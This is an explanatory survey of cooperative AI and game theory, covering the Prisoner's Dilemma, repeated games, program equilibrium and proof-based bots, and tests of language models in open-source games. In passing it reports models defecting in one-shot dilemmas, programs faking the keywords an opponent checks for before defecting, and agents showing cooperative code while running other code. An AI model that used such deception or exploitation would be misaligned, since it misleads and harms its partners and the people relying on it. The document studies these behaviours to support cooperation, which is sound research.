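# How AI agents and people can reach cooperative equilibria: commitment, communication, prediction and changes to the rules

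## What a cooperative equilibrium is and why it is hard to reach

A cooperative equilibrium is a stable way for self-interested agents to act that leaves them all better off than the selfish outcome they would otherwise reach. The agents can be people, companies, states or computer programs. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Cooperative equilibria are hard to reach because each agent, acting alone, often has a reason to break an arrangement that everyone would welcome.

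A *game* has players, a set of actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoffs reflect everything a player cares about, including any concern for fairness or for the partner's welfare. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for what to do in every situation that could arise. If the players move only once and simultaneously, a strategy is just an action, or a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities.

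### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's number first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an everyday example with the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, Rose owns a red one but likes blue better, and each must decide whether to give theirs to the other. Each prefers two caps to one and any cap to none, so keeping their own cap is the better choice whatever the other does, even though both would rather trade than keep the caps they have.

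With the numbers above, if the partner cooperates, a player earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more in both cases, which makes it a *dominant* action. To work this out, a player needs to know only their own payoffs, not the partner's payoffs or whether the partner is rational.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 to 4 by defecting. Nor are the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, because the cooperator can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, even if players can randomise, because any chance of cooperating lowers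 a player's expected payoff. Yet moving together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both players from 1 to 3. This would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Game theorists call an interaction a *social dilemma* when each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

People sometimes cooperate in such games, at least at first. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to a low level as subjects gained experience. Recent language models seem to defect without such experience. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these models almost always defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering.

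### Nearly identical aims are not enough

Cooperation can be hard to reach even when the agents want almost the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example based on a game called the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents together provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two levels, and people outside the game care only about that. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if the levels are equal.

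If both agents choose 7, each earns 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 6 + 4 = 10. More generally, when both choose the same *q* above 0, each earns *q* + 2, and an agent that goes one level lower earns (*q* − 1) + 4, or *q* + 3. Unequal levels are also unstable, because the agent with the higher number gets no bonus and would gain 2 by matching the lower one. At 0, neither agent can go lower, and an agent that raises its quality alone loses its bonus. So the only equilibrium has both agents at 0, earning 2 each and delivering a worthless service.

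The argument also holds when the bonus of 4 is small relative to the quality scale, which it is not on a scale of 0 to 7. With a thousand quality levels and the same bonus, the agents' interests would match the public's almost perfectly, but the only equilibrium would still be 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore argue that aligning each agent with human aims is not enough to align a system of several agents. They add that typical learning algorithms, which are based only on the learner's own payoff, would also converge to the bad equilibrium.

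Kaushik Basu, who devised the game in 1994, reports in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* that most people choose 100 or a number close to it in a version where the logic leads to 2. The unravelling therefore describes people poorly. It is a more serious worry for software that optimises hard, and the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did undercut each other in a small version of the game.

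### Repetition, the standard remedy

Repetition is probably the first reason a game theorist would give for why people cooperate as often as they do. A player who exploits a partner today may meet the same partner tomorrow.

The idea that repeated play can sustain cooperation is as old as the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described a strategy now called *grim trigger*, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

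Whether grim trigger holds up depends on how much the future counts. Let a payoff one round ahead be worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead δ² times as much, and so on, where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1. As Nash also saw, one can read δ either as impatience or as the probability that there will be another round. If both players use grim trigger, each earns

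3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 4 once, and then 1 in every later round because the partner never cooperates again:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is the better choice when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, or **δ ≥ 1/3**. With δ at 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5. With δ at 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25, so the player defects. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change this condition, because the player then faces the same comparison.

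Cooperation here requires that the players not know which round is the last. If both know that it is round 100, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash doubted that human players could reason backwards through a hundred moves, which would help explain what Flood and Dresher saw.

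A punishment also has to be one that a player would carry out. *Subgame perfect equilibrium* requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, once both players are defecting forever, defecting is each one's best reply. Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, does not. After a single defection, two such players take turns defecting against each other. With the payoffs above, the player whose turn it is to retaliate would earn more by cooperating if δ is greater than 1/3.

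Repetition can support many other outcomes too, according to a family of results known as the *folk theorem*. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to by acting together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that lowest payoff is 1 for each player, so steady cooperation at 3 each qualifies. So does a pattern in which both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds the same player always defects and the other still cooperates. This pattern averages about 3.5 for one player and 1.5 for the other, and a threat of permanent defection sustains it if δ is about 0.77 or higher.

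### What repetition leaves open

Some interactions happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example. Even when the game repeats, cooperation can be fragile. They describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players are connected in a social network and news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour. As conditions change gradually, the set of players who can sustain cooperation drops suddenly from everyone to no one.

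Repeating a game can add cooperative equilibria, but everyone defecting in every round remains an equilibrium too. If my partner will defect in every round whatever I do, my best reply is to do the same. Tewolde and colleagues point out that unconditional defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium under the other remedies they study, including reputation systems. These remedies can therefore make cooperation stable, but they don't guarantee that players will cooperate.

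Laboratory evidence supports this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices, to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game that, after rescaling, is the same as the one above.

| Chance of another round | First repeated game | Fifteenth repeated game |
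|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 81% |

Experienced players cooperate much more when the game is more likely to continue, as the theory predicts, while beginners hardly respond. But even among experienced players, only half would cooperate at a continuation probability of 0.5 (the middle row), which is well above the threshold of 1/3.

Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is robust to *strategic uncertainty*, meaning doubt about what the partner will do. With the common payoffs, a player might think the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to always defect. At δ = 0.5, grim trigger earns 6 against the first type of partner and 1 against the second, an average of 3.5. Always defecting earns 5 and 2, which also averages 3.5. Doubt has therefore raised this player's threshold for δ from 1/3 to 1/2.

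### Choosing among equilibria

*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which equilibrium the players will reach when a game has several. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives payoffs for two small games that show the forms this problem takes.

In Stag Hunt, two hunters who hunt stag together earn 3 each. A hunter who hunts hare earns 2 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare, while a lone stag hunter earns 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Neither hunter is tempted to exploit a cooperator, since hunting stag with a partner earns 3 and switching to hare earns only 2. Cooperation can still fail because each hunter fears hunting stag alone. Hunting stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who thinks the other is at least 50% likely to hunt stag too.

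In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, the driver who goes straight gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. There are two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one driver goes straight while the other swerves. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and if both act on that preference, they crash. In a third equilibrium, each driver independently goes straight one time in ten, so they still crash in one meeting out of a hundred.

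Clifton applies the term "social dilemma" to Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The formal definition requires at least one of two motives, greed (a gain from exploiting a cooperator) or fear (a loss from cooperating with a defector). Stag Hunt has only fear, Chicken has only greed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both, each worth 1 with the common payoffs.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains a version of Chicken, because each player may insist on the equilibrium that favors it. Suppose one agent follows the plan described earlier, under which it may defect in even rounds, and its partner follows the same plan with itself as the one who may defect, but in odd rounds. If both agents followed either one of these plans, both would do better than under constant defection. Instead, the partner defects in round 1, as its own plan allows, and the first agent treats this as a breach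 and starts punishing it. Both end up with 1 per round. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn of this outcome, in which each player follows an equilibrium slightly better for itself and the resulting combination is neither an equilibrium nor good for either player. They also report that in experiments standard learning algorithms tend to find mutual defection, even where repetition or open source code makes cooperative equilibria available.

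### Three research agendas

Much of the recent AI work on these problems draws on three documents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperation as its own field of AI research and organised it around four capabilities, each of which addresses a different obstacle. *Understanding* helps when an agent is willing to cooperate but does not know that its partner is too. *Communication* helps in Stag Hunt, where a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag. Neither is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players already know everything relevant and still gain by defecting.

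In this dilemma, the missing capability is *commitment*. If one player promises to cooperate no matter what, the partner does best by defecting and getting 4. A *conditional commitment* is a binding plan whose action depends on the other party's. If one player is bound to cooperate if and only if the partner does, the partner gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, which removes the dilemma. The fourth capability, *institutions*, covers lasting rules that change what players can do or what they gain from it, from informal norms to courts. Dafoe and colleagues also note that cooperation can harm outsiders, as when sellers collude on prices, so "cooperative" describes the result only for the players.

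A player who makes the conditional commitment above would still rather defect once the partner has cooperated, so the partner needs a reason to believe the promise. Clifton's agenda, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, focuses on this problem of credibility, with conflict between powerful AI systems as the main concern. It draws on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational parties go to war. They may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, or they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misstate it. Clifton largely discounts Fearon's remaining explanation, a prize that cannot be divided, because the parties could award the prize based on a trusted simulation of the war instead of fighting.

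Better commitment devices can also do harm by making threats credible. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's instalment on credibility, a threat that would harm the threatener to carry out is not subgame perfect, so a rational target can ignore it. The target loses that protection if the threatener can bind itself in advance. In Chicken, both drivers have a reason to throw out the steering wheel first, and Clifton fears that AI systems could enter similar races to commit.

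Conitzer and Oesterheld ask how AI agents differ from people as players. An AI agent can face an exact copy of itself, show its partner the procedure by which it will decide, or run its partner in advance to see what it does. People are rarely or never in these positions. Each may make cooperation possible in a game played only once, where repetition can't support it.

The ten cases that follow fall roughly into these groups. Readable code allows *program equilibrium*, in which players submit programs that inspect each other before acting. Experiments with language models test how well this works when models write the programs or can see only part of a partner. A player can predict a partner by running it, by modelling how it learns, or just by knowing how similar the two are. The communication cases cover people talking with an AI partner and AI agents making promises that nothing enforces.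 Other cases change the game itself by adding payments or mediators, removing options, or setting rules for a shared resource, and one set of experiments compares several such mechanisms on the same language models. Clifton's concern with conflict leads to *safe Pareto improvements*, which are commitments that leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it.

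## Programs that read each other's source code before acting

Players who act through software can show each other the code that will make their decisions, which may help them cooperate even if they meet only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each about to give away its last $10,000. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays for it. Each also values street cleaning in its own town at 3 units per dollar and places no value on it in the other's town. If both pay for climate work, each gains 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gains 30,000. A fund that cleans streets while the other pays for climate work gains 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. The funds therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which street cleaning is defection.

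Suppose that AI systems manage the funds and that both funds publish their systems' code, perhaps because donors insist on it. Each system can then read the other's code before deciding where the money goes. This is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

### The program game

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) set out the standard model, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other programs as input and outputs an action, or probabilities for several actions. The players then get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. The players are the people or firms that submit the programs, so ordinary game theory applies to them, and there is no need to define what it would mean for a program to be rational.

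Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Others had already applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits J. V. Howard with introducing the concept in 1988. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee and mentions a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein.

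### Promises that go in circles

A player in this game would like to submit the promise "I will cooperate if you do", but taken literally, that promise may not determine what the players do. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that if both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fits. The paper also gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each price would then have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. Programs can have a similar problem, because two programs that each begin by running the other never finish.

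Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by letting a commitment depend on the partner's commitment, but never on the action that results from it. For example, a retailer can promise to match any price a competitor has posted, because the posted price is fixed text. In another example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's type, so every pairing has exactly one outcome. It is then an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, even though the couple's payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

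### Cooperating only with a copy

The flexible lawyer has a simple counterpart in software:

```
if the other program's text is the same as this program's text:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who deviated earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so this is a program equilibrium.

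Tennenholtz extended this method to any game with any number of players. The common program specifies what each player should do and how to punish each possible deviator. If one player's text differs, the others choose the actions that hold that player's payoff as low as possible. Program equilibria can therefore produce any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. This is a folk theorem like the one for repeated games, but it applies to games played only once.

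The restriction to independent randomising matters in some games. In one that Kalai and colleagues describe, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, both get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If they randomise independently, they can't both average more than 3.125, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. The *commitment folk theorem* of Kalai and colleagues removes this limit for two players. Their commitment devices include a lottery that the players run jointly, so that neither can bias it alone. Each player can also make no commitment and play the original game.

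Copy-matching is fragile because it requires identical text. In an interview with Filan (2026) on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld noted that an extra space is enough to break it. A change of wording also breaks it, for example if one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two people who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, but programs that different teams write at different times won't match, and each fund's software may well need code for its own causes.

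Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled that many entries in an early tournament looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and that the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Running the partner

A program can avoid these problems by testing how its partner behaves instead of how its code is written. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program now called the *epsilon-grounded FairBot*, where epsilon (ε) is a small probability such as 1%:

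```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against this program
    and do whatever it does
```

Suppose both players submit this program. Each run stops at once with probability ε and otherwise starts a run of the partner's program. The probability that the chain is still going after *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the process halts with probability 1. The average number of runs is 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. The last run in the chain cooperates, the run before it copies that choice, and so on back to the first, so both players always cooperate.

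To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with probability *p*. The FairBot on the other side then cooperates with probability *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. With the common payoffs, cooperating earns 3*x* on average and defecting earns 4*x* + (1 − *x*), or 3*x* + 1. The average payoff of the player who switched is

3*x* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

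If ε ≤ 2/3, raising *p* never lowers this payoff, so always cooperating earns the player the maximum payoff of 3. If ε is 1%, a program that always defects earns 1.03.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with runs in place of rounds. The chain of runs continues with probability 1 − ε, just as a repeated game continues with probability δ, so the program's threshold, ε ≤ 2/3, is the same condition as tit for tat's, δ ≥ 1/3.

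A larger ε saves computing time but makes the program easier to exploit. At ε = 0.5, the average falls to two runs and the equilibrium still holds, but the program cooperates half the time with a partner that always defects.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see two practical advantages in simulating the partner's program. Programs that behave the same get the same treatment, even if their code differs. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can analyse, such as large neural networks.

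### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A program can also reason about its partner's code without running it. According to Oesterheld, the design below comes from unpublished work by Slepnev, and Bárász and colleagues first published it in 2014. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It also goes by the name DupocBot:

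```
search all proofs of up to k characters
if one of them proves that the other program
cooperates with this program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also state facts about programs. If the system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a partner that defects, so a player who faces it can never earn more than 3. Therefore, if two DupocBots cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium.

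The two programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is not obvious, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other is searching for the same proof about its partner. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the searches would fail and the programs would defect.

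The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. **For any statement P, if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.** A consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the theorem's condition holds only in special cases.

DupocBot is a program that reads its opponent's source code before acting. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. Its code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof of P, and the proof system can establish this from the code alone. The system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can also prove P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

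The argument avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that reads "If this sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate."
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this fact with Ψ itself gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
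3. The programs cooperate whenever they find a proof that they will. So if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate. That is exactly the content of Ψ, so Ψ now has a proof.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate. The whole argument is a finite proof of this, and the programs can find it.

DupocBot needs a limit on proof length to be a real program, because no procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof of any length. If the limit is too low, the program finds no proof and defects even against its copy. Critch and colleagues use a bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that it cooperates with its copy when the limit is large. The proof has to mention the limit *k*, but writing down a number takes only as many characters as it has digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than *k* and fits within the limit once *k* is large enough. As Filan points out, the two players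 can choose different limits, as long as both are high enough.

Finding the proof could still be slow, because trying every string of characters in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that the search order makes no difference to the argument, and that programs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a smarter search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

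Löb's theorem can also produce mutual defection. CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it proves that its partner will defect. Two CupodBots with a large limit on their proof search defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier program because it never exploits a partner that cooperates. The same argument applies with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Each CupodBot proves that the other will defect and therefore defects, which makes the prediction true.

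Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen between organisations. Two firms may cooperate only because neither knows enough about the other to predict a betrayal. If they open their books to each other, each may learn enough to expect one. Critch and colleagues suggest that, before doing so, each firm adopt a policy of cooperating once it has good evidence that the other will.

### Mixing the designs

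Oesterheld proved that the epsilon-grounded FairBot, DupocBot and two other proof-based programs cooperate in every pairing, and every pairing is an equilibrium if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3. This gives them an advantage over the copy-matching program, which defects against all four, because they can cooperate with partners who chose a different design.

FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other, and the proof is short. If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. FairBot is then certain to cooperate too, because it either cooperates straight away or copies DupocBot. So if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, so a proof that FairBot cooperates exists, and both programs cooperate.

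Another program, PrudentBot, is designed mainly to exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. Before cooperating, it therefore also requires a proof that its partner would defect with at least a set probability against a program that always defects. A FairBot with ε at 1% defects against such a program 99% of the time. PrudentBot cooperates with this FairBot if the required probability is 99% or lower, but not if it is higher.

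### Three or more players

Running the other players' programs becomes harder in larger groups. If each of three FairBots runs both of the others, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, or 1.98 when ε is 1%. So the runs usually multiply without end. By Cooper and colleagues' calculation, the chance that they ever stop is ε/(1 − ε), or about 1%.

A program can instead pick one of the other players at random and run only that player's program. This works in a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone. It fails in games where the punishment must target the player who defected first. If I run player 2's program and see it defect, I can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

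Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number of steps. The program then runs the others on a shortened copy of its own random numbers, which places them at earlier steps, so the chain of runs can't be longer than the number drawn. If all the programs also share the same random numbers, this yields a full folk theorem for any number of players, which covers any payoffs the players could reach, even by a joint lottery, provided each player gets more than the others could hold that player to.

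Without shared random numbers, programs that get information about each other only by running each other can't match Tennenholtz's result. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates split 30 gold pieces equally if all cooperate, getting 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. The only effective deterrent is for both of the others to hire lawyers, which gives everyone 9. Copy-matching programs can sustain the equal split, but simulation can't, because a pirate can choose to cooperate at early steps of the simulation and defect at late ones. Each of the others detects the defection only if it happens to be at an even later step, and both must detect it because one lawyer alone achieves nothing.

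### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, which suggests that they must act in opposite ways. This symmetry argument wasn't quite valid, because the swap doesn't extend to the proof system, where the two actions might play different roles.

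In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) repaired the argument by building a proof system in which the actions are interchangeable. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

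DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Each statement turns into the other under the swap, so if the programs have the same limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail and each program falls back on its default, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the common payoffs, DupocBot earns 4 and CupodBot 0, whatever the limit. The argument relies on the symmetric proof system, so other systems could in principle give a different result.

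Duclaux and colleagues also formalized the theory in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Such checking is useful here because intuition is unreliable. The new work overturned an answer that Critch and colleagues had labelled "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner defects". This program defects against a partner that always cooperates, even though mutual cooperation looks certain. Because the partner never defects, the statement is equivalent to "I will not cooperate". A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so the program defects.

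The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its partner is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot it finds none, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof of at most *k* characters that the program's search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails. Whether such a short proof exists is tied to an unsolved problem in logic. DupocBot might therefore defect against a partner that cooperates, because it can't verify that the partner will.

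### From short programs to deployed agents

The programs above are a few lines long, but an AI system may contain a huge neural network. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will output. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld also wondered which real programs people can prove things about. Filan treats the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs, but doesn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs.

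Critch and colleagues are more hopeful and expect the results to carry over to reasoners that can describe computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they require. The programs also don't need to be certain what their partner will do. In one version, a program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its partner cooperates with at least that probability. For *q* = 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time. But they still need a formal proof about that probability, so the difficulty with neural networks remains. Simulation requires less, since a player must be able to run the partner's system but doesn't need to understand it.

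The model also relies on the designers to find and submit a suitable program. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the model doesn't explain how an agent could learn or reason its way to one by itself.

A more basic worry is that the code a player shows may not be the code that runs. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs the programs that players submit, but a real fund could publish a cooperative program and secretly use another. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always switch to a program that looks the same to the partner but takes any action they want. They prove that if players don't choose their programs at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a partner's system on sample inputs doesn't help if the system can distinguish those inputs from the real interaction.

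Some outside check must therefore ensure that the published code determines the action. In the retailers' case, Kalai and colleagues have a newspaper or legal body verify that the advertisements lead to definite prices. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs that a blockchain runs as published. AI systems on a company's private servers offer no such guarantee by default, which is probably the largest gap between theory and practice.

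Even with trustworthy code, the players must still settle on one equilibrium among many. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as in the original game. Oesterheld also described to Filan a lopsided equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other does so 60% of the time. With the common payoffs, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player accepts this because if it submitted any other program, the second player's program would defect and the first would get at most 1. If each player submits the copy-matching program for the deal that favours it, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

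FairBot and DupocBot reduce this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they cooperate with many different partners. But researchers have no formal definition of the robustness they want, and Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at a conference found this strange. For instance, it is unclear how a program should treat a partner that cooperates 95% of the time. FairBot would also cooperate about 95% of the time, while DupocBot would find no proof of cooperation and defect.

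Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population might reach when players choose among eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They found three groups of equilibria. After adding 1 to all of the study's payoffs to match the commonly used ones, each player gets 3 in the first group, 2.5 in the second and 1 in the third. In every equilibrium of the fully cooperative group, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

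They then simulated *replicator dynamics*, a model of a population in which strategies that earn more than average grow in share. Every population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. But six of the original eight programs already react to what their partner would do, so conditional cooperation did not have to evolve in these populations.

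## Language models that write open programs, and what partial transparency does

Researchers who knew the theory wrote the programs in the previous section, but a deployed agent would have to find a suitable program by itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They first checked whether models can predict a program's behavior from its code, and then had models write programs and play against each other.

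### Predicting cooperation from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's SPARC test (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation) uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. A model reads the code of one strategy, on average 76 lines long, and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the right answers by running the strategies.

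A class name such as "TitForTat" would reveal the answer, so the test has three versions. The plain version is the original code. The masked version has no comments and uses meaningless class names. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions and variables with random strings. The table shows the share of correct answers when models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Plain | Masked | Obfuscated |
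|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models scored at most a few points lower without the names, so they seem to follow the program's logic. Reasoning made a much bigger difference. Mistral Small, for example, scored 40% on plain code when it had to answer at once and 80% when it could reason first. Models did worse on strategies that randomise.

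SPARC covers only part of what a player needs to know. Tit for tat and a program that cooperates with everyone both count as "yes", because neither defects against a constant cooperator. A player deciding whether it can defect without retaliation would have to tell them apart, which SPARC doesn't test.

The tested models are also old, with none newer than 2025. Later Claude models did a much harder task of the same kind when they wrote most of the machine-checked proofs about such programs for Duclaux and colleagues. Current models would therefore probably score at least as well as the tested ones.

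### Rewriting a program after reading the opponent's

In the second experiment, two agents played ten *meta-rounds*. In each meta-round, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing, each agent saw the results so far and its opponent's program from the previous meta-round. While running, each program could also read the opponent's current code. Kimi K2 wrote all the programs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

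One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with its traditional payoffs, which match those in the earlier examples except that a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Players cooperate by collecting only their own colour.

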